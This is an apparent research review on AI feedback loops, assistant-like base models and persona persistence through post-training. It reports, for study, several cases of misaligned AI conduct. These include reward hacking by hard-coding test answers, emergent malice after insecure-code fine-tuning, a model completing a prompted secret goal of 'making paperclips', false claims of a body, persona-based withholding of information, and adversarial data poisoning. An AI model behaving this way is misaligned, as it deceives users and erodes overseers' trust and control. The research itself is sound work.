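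Deliberate opponents can do more damage than people who have different tastes. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) imagine a company that hires people to pick bad outputs on a competitor's service. They show that the model still moves towards genuine users' preferences if the attackers' rewards are positively correlated with the users' rewards. A negative correlation removes this guarantee, but the loop can still succeed, as in the example with a fifth of selectors opposed.

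Wei and Zhang then looked for the most damaging attack. They gave the ten CIFAR-10 classes rewards from 10 for aeroplanes down to 1 for trucks, and let an algorithm choose which 20 percent of preference comparisons to reverse. After one round, the average reward was 6.36 with honest choices and between 5.47 and 5.65 under the attacks. After repeated rounds of one attack, the model mostly produced the classes that users liked least. Reversing the same number of comparisons at random did less harm, though the results varied a lot between runs.

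Mixing in real photographs moved the outputs back towards the real class proportions, but it did not bring them closer to what users wanted. Wei and Zhang also report that image quality did not fall much during the attack, so a developer who checked only quality could miss the change.

### Preferences that follow the model

People's tastes may also adapt to what models show them. Wei and colleagues represent a preference as a list of weights on features such as tone or topic. After each round, the weights move part of the way towards the average features of the model's new outputs. If the model trains only on selected outputs, any option with a large enough early lead can win permanently, because people also come to like it more as its share grows.

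In a CIFAR-10 experiment, an initial preference for aeroplanes raised their share of the model's outputs from about 10 percent to over 95 percent in 20 rounds, and an initial preference for cats shifted the outputs towards cats. But in the main runs, people's preferences moved only 1 percent of the way towards the model's outputs each round. Fixed preferences would have produced much the same results, so the experiments are stronger evidence about selection than about changing preferences. When preferences adapted much faster, the outputs concentrated on one class more slowly, because preferences first moved towards the model's still varied outputs.

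According to the theory, enough real data leads the loop to the same end point wherever it starts. But the formal guarantee allows at most one-sixth synthetic data even with the weakest possible selection, and less than one part in ten billion at the selection strength used in the experiments. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that these are worst-case constants, and their runs with 10 percent synthetic data stayed close to balanced from both starting points.

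They also found that the choice of real data matters as well as the amount. When half of the training data was real and spread evenly over the ten classes, none of the four classes they wanted to protect stayed above the target of 8 percent. All four stayed above it when only a third of the data was real but almost all of that third came from those classes. For a text corpus, this suggests that a modest amount of well-chosen human writing could protect a style better than a larger amount of ordinary web text. The method worked less well for GPT-2, where the protected topic reached 14 percent, just short of the 15 percent target.

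### How closely the web resembles these loops

Many models on the web train on one another's outputs. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two models that exchange data while serving users with different preferences. More human curation of one model's data can make that model worse by its own users' standards, because the change spreads to the other model and comes back in altered form. In the single-model theory, more curation always helps. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that a model can train entirely on another model's outputs without collapsing if the other model learns only from stable sources. The number of models on the web therefore doesn't determine whether their feedback loops amplify a preference or cancel it.

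Selection on the web happens in several steps. Someone decides whether to post a chatbot's answer, readers vote on it, a search engine ranks it and a developer's classifier scores it. If one step multiplied the odds of a style by 1.5, another by 1.2 and so on, together they could easily double the odds. But one step can also undo another, as when a classifier scores formal prose highly and readers upvote jokes. The owners of many commercial pages may not select at all and just publish whatever the model writes. The people who do select may be unrepresentative. Ferbach and colleagues note that the raters behind one widely used set of image preferences came mostly from rich, educated Western countries.

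Unlike the people in these models, a quality classifier also selects among human documents. Suppose that half of each new crawl is unselected output from the latest model, the other half is human text, 10 percent of which has the style, and a filter doubles the odds of the style across the whole crawl. The style then settles at 40 percent of the filtered corpus, compared with 25 percent when selection applies only to the model's outputs. Human text limits the style less in this case because the filter has already raised the style's share of that text.

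For now, the large stock of old text probably slows the loop more than anything else. Models wrote roughly a quarter of recent crawlable pages by the broadest estimate, but their share of a corpus built from many years of crawls may be only a few percent. At such shares, the style in the doubling example stays close to its human frequency. Old text would slow the loop less if developers relied more on recent crawls or on text generated by their own models, as Alibaba did for Qwen2. Training on their own models' text also makes the loop much shorter than when text passes through the public web. The style's share of new human writing may not stay at 10 percent either, since Wei and colleagues cite research in which writing with a language model changed the tone, vocabulary and meaning of people's text.

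Most of the experiments use small images, and the one on text fine-tunes a very small model on a few thousand news items per round. Nobody in this line of work has repeatedly pretrained large language models on a changing web corpus. The theory also leaves out post-training. It assumes that each model's published text has the style the model has just learned, but most model-written text online probably comes from post-trained chatbots.

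If post-training sets a chatbot's style afresh each time, the style can't keep becoming more common with each round. Suppose chatbots use a certain style in 60 percent of their answers, whatever their base models were like, and write half of each new corpus. If the style appears in 10 percent of the human half, it reaches 35 percent of the whole corpus after one round and stays there. The growth in the doubling example depends on each chatbot keeping some of what its base model learned from earlier chatbots.

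## Why recent base models act like assistants

If chatbot text on the web shapes later models, the effect should be visible in base models, before any post-training. Some people who work with base models claim that one trained on text collected since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 tends to continue an ambiguous prompt in the voice of a chatbot, while an older model would more often have continued it as a forum post, a novel or a list of questions.

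The claim that recent base models act like assistants is stronger than the claim that they can imitate chatbots. A model might imitate a chatbot convincingly when the prompt specifies one, but rarely act like one when the prompt doesn't specify the speaker. Most of the evidence comes from prompts that specify a chatbot.

### Refusals from base models

Post-training teaches chatbots to refuse harmful requests, so refusals from a base model are a convenient sign of an assistant persona. In 2024, interpretability researchers gave 100 harmful requests to three base models (Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B) and their chat versions. They counted a completion as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The base models refused 48 percent of the requests on average, and the chat versions refused 90 percent.

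Many refusals from the Qwen and Gemma base models read much like a chat model's. In both families, the base and chat versions also seemed to share an internal representation of refusal. This suggests that post-training strengthened an ability the base model already had.

LLaMA 1 is the most informative of the three because its training text predates ChatGPT. It refused about half of the requests, so a base model doesn't need to train on chatbot text to refuse. But its refusals were short and blunt, whereas its chat version, Vicuna, gave long, moralistic explanations. LLaMA 1 also often produced what the researchers called "incompetent" refusals, in which the speaker claims not to understand the request or know how to help. Another group had already found refusals in the base version of Llama 2 7B, whose data ends in September 2022.

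The three models differ in size, developer and data as well as date, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of date. With 100 requests, a refusal rate near 50 percent also has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

The prompts also made the context clear by presenting each request as part of a dialogue with an assistant. In a follow-up test, Pythia 12B, an older model trained on the Pile, refused 13 percent of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant". It refused all of them when the prompt first described a chat with an artificial intelligence assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", although many of these refusals were incompetent. This increase of 87 percentage points was about twice the average gap between the base and chat models in the main test.

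A refusal rate combines the model's guess about who is speaking with its expectation of what that speaker would do. For a prompt $c$ and possible speakers $s$,

$$P(\text{refusal}\mid c) = \sum_s P(s\mid c)\,P(\text{refusal}\mid s, c)$$

A model might assign a 20 percent probability to the speaker being a chatbot, 30 percent to a human assistant and 50 percent to somebody else. If these speakers refuse 90, 40 and 10 percent of the time, the model refuses 35 percent of the time, and about half of its refusals sound like a chatbot's. A model trained without any chatbot text would refuse just as often if it gave human assistants half of the probability and a 60 percent refusal rate, and other speakers still refused 10 percent of the time, but none of its refusals would sound like a chatbot's. LLaMA 1 refuses at a similar rate to later models but in different words, which is compatible with chatbot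 text having changed which speakers the later models predict.

### Informal samples from DeepSeek-V3.1-Base

More recent, though anecdotal, examples come from DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. A forum commenter gave the model prompts formatted like chat logs or like code that calls a commercial chatbot. Asked how to make a quick buck, the simulated assistant wrote a numbered list of ideas with bold headings, such as freelancing and online surveys, and ended by urging the user to put safety and financial well-being first. In other prompts, the user offered to grant the assistant a wish. When the code specified Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, the simulated assistant replied that an AI language model has no personal wishes. When the code specified OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, it wished for peace and understanding.

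The commenter picked each example from two to ten candidates, mainly to avoid odd formatting. In one of about 30 samples, the simulated assistant wished to kill the president. The commenter guessed that the model had learned such answers from jailbreaks and dark role-play that people share online.

In another informal experiment, somebody prompted the same model to write conversations between a human and "Claude-5", "GPT-5" or "Grok-5", and generated 50 completions for each name. Many were incoherent. The coherent ones included ordinary questions and answers, help with code, and assistants that praised vague theories. One simulated GPT-5 said it had no feelings, while another said it was conscious. A few of the simulated assistants behaved like film villains.

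These samples show that DeepSeek-V3.1-Base can reproduce how particular chatbots write and what people say about them. They also show that the model associates AI assistants with stories and jokes as well as with the polite character that developers train. Every prompt named a chatbot or used a chat format, so the samples don't show what the model does when the speaker is unclear.

### Models from before and after ChatGPT

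Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, compares small base models trained on corpora from different periods. Pythia-410M was trained on the Pile, which researchers assembled before chatbot transcripts were common. OLMo 2 1B, from the series before Olmo 3, was trained on a later corpus that contains some transcripts. Šekrst tested 34 checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) of Pythia and 32 of OLMo. Each checkpoint generated 1,250 continuations of prompts about having an inner life. Some prompts were bare questions, some were questions set in a story about a chatbot, and some asked who might have made a certain statement.

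Of Pythia's 42,500 continuations, 62 contained first-person text in which the speaker seemed to be an AI, and all of these were accidental. Of OLMo's roughly 40,000 continuations, 765 contained such text. The increase may be an effect of OLMo's later corpus. OLMo had learned to write dialogue for an AI character, but it seldom took that role without a cue. Prompts that asked for a story about a chatbot produced 74 percent of its cases, and the rate after a bare question was 0.8 percent.

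Šekrst also measured how the models would complete "As an AI language model, I don't have", and predicted that "feelings" would become more likely in OLMo as it read text from the chatbot period. Instead, the probability of "feelings" stayed at or below 2 percent from the first billion tokens on and ended at 0.13 percent, compared with 96 percent for "access". Fine-tuning on example dialogues then raised the probability of "feelings" to 25 percent.

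These models are far smaller than DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, and Pythia and OLMo differ in more than the date of their training text. Šekrst's count also includes only speakers who identify themselves as an AI, so it would miss a model that answers with a chatbot's tidy lists and even tone but never says it is one. Counting denials of an inner life instead would cause the opposite error. OLMo's final base model denied having an inner life in 41 percent of its answers to bare questions, although its speakers almost never claimed to be machines.

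*The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) also finds a large role for post-training. It compares 67 models before and after post-training on a 48-item questionnaire and concludes that post-training installs a "warm self-portrait". As Šekrst points out, the base models could answer only with numbers on a response scale, so the study doesn't show how they would describe themselves in free text.

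Models trained only on old text could give a cleaner baseline. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 7.24 billion parameters, trained on text from 1700 to 1913. Both teams released base versions and report evaluations of knowledge, reasoning and whether later events are improbable under the model, but they don't report whether the base models refuse requests or answer ambiguous prompts as helpful assistants.

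The chat versions are less useful for this purpose. Levine and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on texts such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks, to avoid giving it modern expectations of a chat assistant. They then used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers during further training, and an earlier 7-billion-parameter version was "speaking in listicles" after this stage. A model can therefore pick up a chatbot's habits from another model's judgments even if its pretraining text is almost a century old.

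Luo and colleagues warn that modern instruction data can introduce modern language even after every modern fact is removed. They limited responses in their fine-tuning data to words from a historical source passage and a short list of common function words.

### The assistant as a helpful human

Base models may also contain a concept of a good assistant that has little to do with AI. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this concept in models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They had chat models play characters from a list of 275, including an editor, a jester and a ghost, and averaged the activations for each character. They also averaged the activations when the model answered as itself, and subtracted the average for the characters. The result is a direction in activation space that points from other characters towards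 the usual assistant.

Lu and colleagues extracted this direction from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, then added it to the activations of the base versions while those models completed sentence openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". They collected 400 completions per opening at each strength of the direction. As the strength increased, the completions more often described supportive professionals such as therapists and consultants, and the speakers more often called themselves friendly, kind or helpful. Mentions of a spiritual or religious purpose became much rarer. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant persona comes mainly from helpful human characters and becomes associated with being an AI later, during post-training.

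Google and Meta released these models in 2024, so their corpora could already have contained chatbot text. If the models had learned what a helpful speaker is like mainly from chatbot transcripts, one might expect the added direction to produce more machine speakers and fewer therapists. However, the sentence openings probably favoured human speakers, since people write "My job is to" about their work far more often than chatbots do. Because researchers added the direction, the experiment also doesn't show whether a base model would move that way on its own.

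Lu and colleagues also found that the main differences between characters were nearly identical in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 27B. They fed the base model text that the chat version had written, so the result is good evidence that the base model can distinguish these characters in text it is given, but weaker evidence about which ones it tends to generate.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, used a similar method to find out when such representations form. They tested 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. At each one, the model continued stories about characters who did or did not have one of four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour), and the difference in activations gave a direction for that trait.

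Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens, though humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The early directions were only roughly aligned with the final ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions), but adding them to the finished chat model still made it express the traits more strongly. The main findings also held for Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data.

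The Olmo 3 team added its instruction data only in midtraining, so a model evidently doesn't need that data to represent character traits. But none of the four traits is the assistant persona, and a model that can represent evil early in training does not write as a villain by default. Early representations make it easier to select a persona with later data, but they don't explain why a base model would default to one.

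### Leaked chatbot transcripts

The most obvious explanation for why recent base models act like assistants is that people have posted a great deal of chatbot output online. This accounts well for details that older human text could not supply, such as the disclaimers that DeepSeek-V3.1-Base wrote for Claude 3.5 Haiku. It also fits the difference between LLaMA 1's blunt refusals and the polished ones from Qwen and Gemma.

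Leaked text can have a large effect on some prompts even if it is rare in the corpus. Suppose, hypothetically, that chatbot transcripts make up 0.1 percent of documents and that half of them open with a direct request. If 0.5 percent of other documents also open that way, transcripts account for about 9 percent of all documents that do. A speaker label such as "Assistant" could raise that share much further, because few other documents use it. A perfect predictor would then usually write as a chatbot after the label, occasionally after a bare request, and almost never in the middle of a newspaper article.

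Leakage alone doesn't explain why LLaMA 1 and Pythia 12B refuse requests. In a comparison, Šekrst found little sign that leakage makes base models speak as an AI by default. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile's 383 billion tokens. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma v1.7, which Šekrst used to approximate OLMo 2's corpus.

That corpus may be poor evidence about the newest models, though. Chatbot text has become much more common on the web, and most of it isn't labelled as chatbot-written. Training on it could teach a later model to organise an answer like a chatbot without teaching it to describe itself as one. There is therefore good evidence that leakage affects what recent models have learned about chatbots, but still little evidence that it affects how they respond to ambiguous prompts.

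### Instruction data in the training mix

Developers also add requests with helpful responses to the training mix, as Alibaba did for Qwen2. These examples could explain a stronger tendency to act like an assistant than leaked transcripts can, because they are concentrated and usually come late in training. In the 2024 refusal test, the base version of Qwen 1.5 had no trouble with its developer's chat template, while Gemma 2 mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense when given its own. This suggests that Qwen 1.5 had seen its template before, though Alibaba did not fully disclose the model's training data.

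Šekrst's counts show that concentration may matter a lot. At the rate found in Dolma, OLMo 2's four trillion tokens of pretraining data would have contained "as an AI language model" about 1,100 times. The fine-tuning dialogues contain it about 1,700 times in only 0.65 billion tokens. Although the totals are similar, "feelings" was still a rare completion after pretraining, and fine-tuning on the dialogues made it almost 200 times more likely. In the dialogues, "as an AI language model" is said mainly by the assistant, so the model learns who says it and when. The comparison is confounded because fine-tuning also came last and consisted almost entirely of dialogue.

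Those dialogues are a version of the Tulu 3 collection, which also supplied part of Olmo 3's midtraining data. Olmo 3's base model was thus trained on text that OLMo 2 was not trained on until post-training. If concentrated instruction data creates the default, Olmo 3 should begin to answer bare questions as an assistant during midtraining. An easy test is to run Šekrst's prompts on the released checkpoints from before and after that stage.

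The format of the instruction data could affect which prompts bring out assistant behaviour. The finished OLMo 2 assistant referred to itself as an AI in 33.8 percent of Šekrst's samples with its chat template, and in 5.2 percent when the same prompts came as plain text. The Olmo 3 team removed chat templates from its midtraining data, so any assistant behaviour learned there should be tied to plain-text requests, on which a base model is supposed to be neutral.

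For most commercial models, outsiders can't test this explanation because they don't know what was in the corpus. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on post-training, describes a similar problem with Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. Some models have improved on benchmarks after researchers trained them with random rewards, which should help only if the base model had already seen closely related material. But without the corpus, nobody can prove exactly why these models behave as they do.

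Instruction data in pretraining is the best candidate explanation for why recent base models default so strongly to acting like assistants, because it directly trains them to follow a request with a helpful response. It can't explain refusals in models trained without it, as LLaMA 1 appears to have been. The evidence so far comes mainly from fine-tuning experiments and developers' descriptions of their pretraining data, rather than from comparisons of base models trained with and without instruction data.

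### Safety filtering

As in the earlier burglary example, a filter that removes harmful replies but keeps refusals makes a refusal the more likely continuation. Gemma 2's safety filtering could have contributed to its refusals in this way, without adding any chatbot transcripts.

This explanation accounts for much less of the behaviour than the others. It predicts more refusals of harmful requests, but no change in how a model answers a harmless question about making money. A filter also cannot create the phrase "As an AI" if no document contains it. If a model's refusals use chatbot wording, the filter must have made existing chatbot refusals more common in the training data, so both filtering and leakage would have contributed.

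None of the refusal tests compares models that differ only in safety filtering, so the case for this explanation rests on arithmetic and one developer's stated policy. It is the least tested of the four explanations.

### What human text says about assistants

Human-written text contains refusals, such as a shop assistant turning down a customer who wants help with a theft, or a forum member writing "Sorry, I can't help with that" about a broken printer. A model trained only on human text should therefore produce some refusals, and more for some speakers than for others. It can reasonably be expected to refuse less often if the prompt labels the second speaker "Henchman" instead of "Assistant".

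LLaMA 1 and Pythia 12B are the strongest evidence for this explanation. Their refusals are often clumsy or ignorant, as one would expect if a common source were people online saying they don't know how to do something. Helpful professionals appeared when Lu and colleagues pushed base models towards the assistant persona, which also fits this explanation.

Pythia refused only 13 percent of requests when the prompt identified it only by the label "Assistant", so training on human text had not led it to associate assistants strongly with refusal. It refused 100 percent when the prompt described a polite AI assistant. Older text contains plenty of fictional robots and some customer-service bots, so Pythia could combine "polite", "helpful" and "artificial intelligence" into a character without having been trained on ChatGPT transcripts. This explains why older models can play an assistant when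 asked, but not why models trained after 2022 would do so more often when the prompt doesn't ask for one.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A controlled experiment would start from a web crawl that ends before November 2022 and train four models that differ only in their data. One version of the corpus would add chatbot transcripts and articles in about the proportion found in a recent crawl, a second would go through a safety filter, a third would have both treatments, and a fourth would have neither. Each model would then go through midtraining twice from the same checkpoint, once with instruction data and once without, giving eight base models from four pretraining runs.

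Whenever the researchers add or remove text, they would need to swap it with human text on similar subjects, so that the models train on the same number of tokens and the same topics. An extra version of the instruction data, with responses written by people who had never used a chatbot, would also help. Comparing it with the model-written version would show whether the behaviour comes from the format, in which a helpful answer follows a request, or from the chatbot's prose.

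Write $y_{LIF}$ for how often a model behaves like an assistant, where $L$, $I$ and $F$ are 1 if its data included leaked chatbot text, instruction data and safety filtering, and 0 if not. The model with none of them gives $y_{000}$, which measures what human text produces alone. Leaked text by itself adds $y_{100} - y_{000}$. The explanations could also reinforce one another, and for leaked text and instruction data the extra effect is

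$$(y_{110} - y_{010}) - (y_{100} - y_{000})$$

If a base model acted like an assistant 5 percent of the time with neither leaked text nor instruction data, 12 percent with leaked text alone, 30 percent with instruction data alone and 60 percent with both, leaked text would add 7 points without instruction data and 30 points with it, a difference of 23 points. There would then be no simple answer to which source is responsible, since instruction data would have made the model use what it had learned from leaked text.

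The prompts should range from a bare question, through dialogues with different speaker labels, to an explicit description of an AI. They should include harmless and impossible requests as well as harmful ones, to show whether a model refuses because a request is harmful or apologises whatever the request. Human readers who don't know which model wrote a response would then record separately whether the speaker claims to be an AI, answers directly, or refuses, and whether the prose sounds like a chatbot's. The explanations predict different results on these measures.

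| Main source of the behaviour | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Leaked transcripts | More speakers who claim to be an AI, and more chatbot phrasing |
| Instruction data | More direct, helpful answers to bare requests on any subject |
| Safety filtering | More refusals of harmful requests, with little change elsewhere |
| Human text | Similar behaviour in all eight models, with large changes when the speaker's label changes |

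Detecting a 10-point difference near a rate of 50 percent would take about 400 requests per model, rather than the 100 in the 2024 test. The researchers would also need to repeat each training run with different random starting points, because two networks trained on the same data can differ by chance. This would be expensive at 7 billion parameters but feasible, since O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of about that size to study filtering biology text.

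An easier first step is to test existing models. DatedGPT is a family of models with about 1.3 billion parameters, each trained only on data up to a particular year, and base versions are available. If assistant-like answers to bare questions rose sharply in the models whose training data includes 2023, this would support leakage, although other things on the web also changed that year.

The two talkie models are separated by a much larger gap in time. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* lists a model trained on pre-1931 text alongside a "modern twin", a base model with the same architecture and training compute that Levine and colleagues trained on FineWeb. Any difference between them could come from anything written since 1930, including customer-service pages and science fiction, so it would not show that chatbot text in particular was the cause. If the pre-1931 model also answered a bare request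 in a polite, helpful voice, that would be strong evidence that human-written text contributes to this behavior. The researchers would still have to check for leaked modern documents, because the model has knowledge of the United Nations.

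## Whether traits learned in pretraining survive post-training

Most people only use chatbots that have been through post-training, not base models. If post-training overwrites what the corpus taught about assistants, hidden objectives in pretraining matter mainly to researchers, and a chatbot's style can't build up from one generation of models to the next. If some of what the corpus taught remains, the people who choose pretraining text also help determine the finished assistant's character.

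### An underspecified character

In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argues that the assistant began as a character with almost nothing written about it. Its first developers asked a network to predict how a helpful AI would reply, before any such AI existed for the training text to describe. They wanted the character to be helpful, harmless and honest, but those traits don't settle what it enjoys, what it fears or how it regards its makers. Text by and about chatbots has since filled in some of these gaps. Some of that text is research on how AI systems might deceive or harm people, and nostalgebraist worries that it teaches later models to expect assistants to behave that way.

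In a reply on the AI Alignment Forum, Evan Hubinger agreed with most of the essay but doubted that writing about misalignment has a substantial effect. He imagined a base model with only two personas, one good and one bad. He suggested that discussion of misaligned AI might shift their relative weight by a couple of bits, but that post-training applies far more pressure and would outweigh the shift.

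His argument is easiest to check if post-training examples are treated as evidence about who the assistant is. For prompts $x_i$ and replies $y_i$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{examples})}{P(\text{good}\mid\text{examples})} = \frac{P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{good})}\,\prod_i \frac{P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{bad})}{P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{good})}$$

Suppose the bad persona starts with a 10 percent probability and online discussion adds two bits, which multiplies its odds by four and raises its probability to 31 percent. If the good persona is twice as likely as the bad one to give each post-training reply, 20 independent examples reduce the bad persona's probability to less than one in two million, so the two bits make almost no practical difference.

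But post-training can outweigh the prior only on questions where its examples distinguish the personas. A persona that behaves well in every situation post-training covers, and badly in others, would give the same replies as the good one during post-training. Each ratio would then be 1, and the probability would stay at 31 percent however many examples the developers used.

Vivek Hebbar objected that real training may be "extremely non-Bayesian", so such arguments may not work. He thought Hubinger's point roughly halved the worry at best, and suggested studying how well early biases resist later training. Jan Kulveit suggested that heavy pressure could itself make something persist, such as a persona that has learned to live under surveillance and is fluent in doublethink.

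Sam Marks also doubted that adding reassuring text to the pretraining corpus would help much, because the model later gets new evidence about its situation that developers can't control through that corpus. Developers will probably reward some bad behaviour by accident, as when a model passes a coding test by hard-coding the expected answer. Users can also give a deployed model text, true or false, that portrays humans as its enemies.

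### What the persona selection model predicts

Eight months after the essay, Marks and colleagues gave a more systematic account, the persona selection model. It holds that a base model can simulate many characters and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, a training example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that prompt, so one can predict the example's effect by asking what that character would be like.

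They use this rule to explain emergent misalignment. Researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code in response to ordinary coding requests, and the models began to express a desire to harm people. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's code is more likely than most to be malicious, so the examples count as evidence for a malicious character. Similar code didn't have this effect when the prompts asked for insecure code, because a helpful programmer would write it too.

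If this is right, pretraining can affect a finished assistant in two ways. It supplies traits that post-training never tests, and it determines what a post-training example implies about the speaker. For example, training on insecure code would do more damage if the pretraining corpus usually showed the programmers who write it as malicious rather than tired.

Marks and colleagues give several examples of the first effect. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie. Probably no one rewarded the models for these claims, but human writers often mention their bodies and clothes.

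In a more worrying example, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants and began its private reasoning for it with words about not revealing a secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", a stock goal in stories and essays about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal. But the researchers had already supplied the idea of a secret goal, so the result is better evidence of where the model gets its idea of a bad AI than of its usual goals. In his reply to nostalgebraist, Chris Leong wrote that he had become less dismissive of the risk from published alignment research after seeing Claude quote its own scenario.

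Training a model on statements about an assistant can influence how the model behaves as that assistant, even without examples of the behaviour. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the claim that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although it had not been trained on any demonstrations of this.

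The most direct test of nostalgebraist's worry is a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues, who changed how much pretraining text described AI systems behaving well or badly. According to Marks and colleagues, even after post-training, the assistant behaved worse if it had been trained on more descriptions of malign AI and better if it had been trained on more descriptions of benign AI. Hubinger had expected the prior to shift a little, however, and his doubt was about the size of the effect. How much of the difference would remain after the far heavier post-training of a commercial model is a separate question.

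Marks and colleagues now favour adding stories about admirable AIs to training data. They think the stories would be most useful for teaching traits that are rare in human characters, such as comfort with being switched off or with having many copies of oneself. This is compatible with Marks's earlier doubts, since the stories can be worth adding even if they don't provide most of the safety.

They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their theory explains. The network might be purely a simulator, or it might have aims of its own and play the Assistant as an actor would. They also consider a simple mechanism that switches between personas. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a liar, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case, no character lies, but the system as a whole still withholds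 information it has. Studying each character's honesty would not reveal this.

Some of their own evidence suggests that post-training does more than choose a character. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a task it likes and a harmful one it dislikes. When the model continued the message, it wrote the outcome that led to the preferred task 88 percent of the time and the other outcome 1 percent of the time. Over many versions of the test, its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The post-trained model was writing the user's turn rather than the Assistant's, so the Assistant's preferences had apparently spread to other text.

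Marks and colleagues expect that more post-training could teach models more from scratch and make the theory less accurate. They did not notice this during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they offer that as an impression rather than a measurement.

### Value reflections from the start of pretraining

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added comments by a chosen character to the pretraining corpus and tested what remained of the character after post-training. They began with a "constitution", a document that sets out the character's values. They then used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an Alibaba model, to write short first-person comments on parts of web documents, citing relevant articles of the constitution. These comments, called reflections, average 53 tokens. Each follows a special marker that also introduces the assistant's replies in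 post-training.

The team added a reflection to every document that a safety classifier rated as harmful, and to a random set of harmless documents of equal total length. These 51.4 million documents made up about a tenth of the corpus, but the reflections increased the number of tokens by only about 0.55 percent. The largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. The values were a hidden objective because the loss had no explicit term for them, although the team chose and published them openly.

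The experiment compared five versions of the model. One trained on the corpus without reflections, and another trained without learning from the harmful documents. The other three differed in when reflections appeared: throughout pretraining, only in midtraining, or at both stages. In the midtraining-only version, the annotated documents appeared again at the end, but the network learned only from their reflections, so it learned from the same tokens as the version with reflections throughout. Midtraining usually has a falling learning rate, though, so any difference between these two versions may come from the size of the updates as well as their timing.

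All five versions then went through the same post-training on 300,000 short conversations. A tenth of the prompts were about safety and the rest were general requests. The same Qwen model wrote the replies, following the same constitution and including first-person reflections.

Moral dilemmas with two options tested values beyond the constitution's explicit rules. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients keep access to it. The models trained on reflections from the start chose the risky option less often, and they ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values. The other three versions favoured learning and creativity. Adding reflections only in midtraining did not improve results on the dilemmas.

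The advantage of starting early grew with the amount of training. On the risky dilemmas, it was about 4 percentage points for the model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and about 19 points for the larger model. On the harder questions about the constitution, it rose from about 7 to 14 points. The comparison is promising, but two sizes with no repeated runs from different starting points are not enough to establish a trend.

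Refusals followed a different pattern. All three versions trained with reflections resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) better than the two without, and adding reflections only in midtraining worked at least as well as including them from the start. A developer who only wants to reduce successful jailbreaks may therefore have little reason to change the whole corpus.

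The benefits also depended on post-training that suited the character. When the team kept the prompts but used the original replies from the source datasets, the early reflections no longer gave an advantage on the risky dilemmas. Minder and colleagues use the term *persona binding* for the missing step, in which post-training attaches the assistant to the character already in the network. The persona selection model offers a plausible explanation. Replies in another voice are evidence that the assistant is a different character, so the early values can remain in the network without determining how the assistant replies.

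A further experiment gives clearer evidence that some of what the model learned in pretraining survived. For each of five articles of the constitution, the team removed every post-training example that cited it, then tested the finished model with prompts that should bring it up. The model without reflections never cited the missing article, which it had no way to learn about. The model with reflections from the start cited four of the five articles when they were missing, but overall it cited the missing articles only 21 percent as often as it did after full post-training. Those citations can only have come from pretraining, although citing an article is easier than acting on it.

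The team also tried to remove the values by training the finished assistants on 60,000 chemistry examples. Every version then did worse on the constitution and the dilemmas, but the early versions stayed ahead. On one test, direct harmful requests succeeded about 2 percent of the time before this training and 20 to 60 percent of the time afterwards. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2 percent for every version.

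In another test, the team removed the direction in the network's activations associated with refusing. In a third, they replaced the assistant's special marker with an ordinary word. Both changes broke the models' resistance to jailbreaks, and the models with reflections lost the most resistance. Their answers about values changed less, especially when only the marker changed. The team suggests that cleaner internal representations of harm may make refusals easier to disable.

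Minder and colleagues' evidence doesn't support their conclusion that post-training cannot install values a model did not learn in pretraining. They used fairly light fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning, which commercial developers now use on a very large scale. Raising the share of safety examples from 0 to 60 percent had little effect on values, but those examples mainly teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The early models' ranking of values also correlates strongly with the rankings of aligned frontier models. Unless the frontier models had similar reflections in pretraining, which outsiders can't check, heavier post-training can produce a similar ranking without them.

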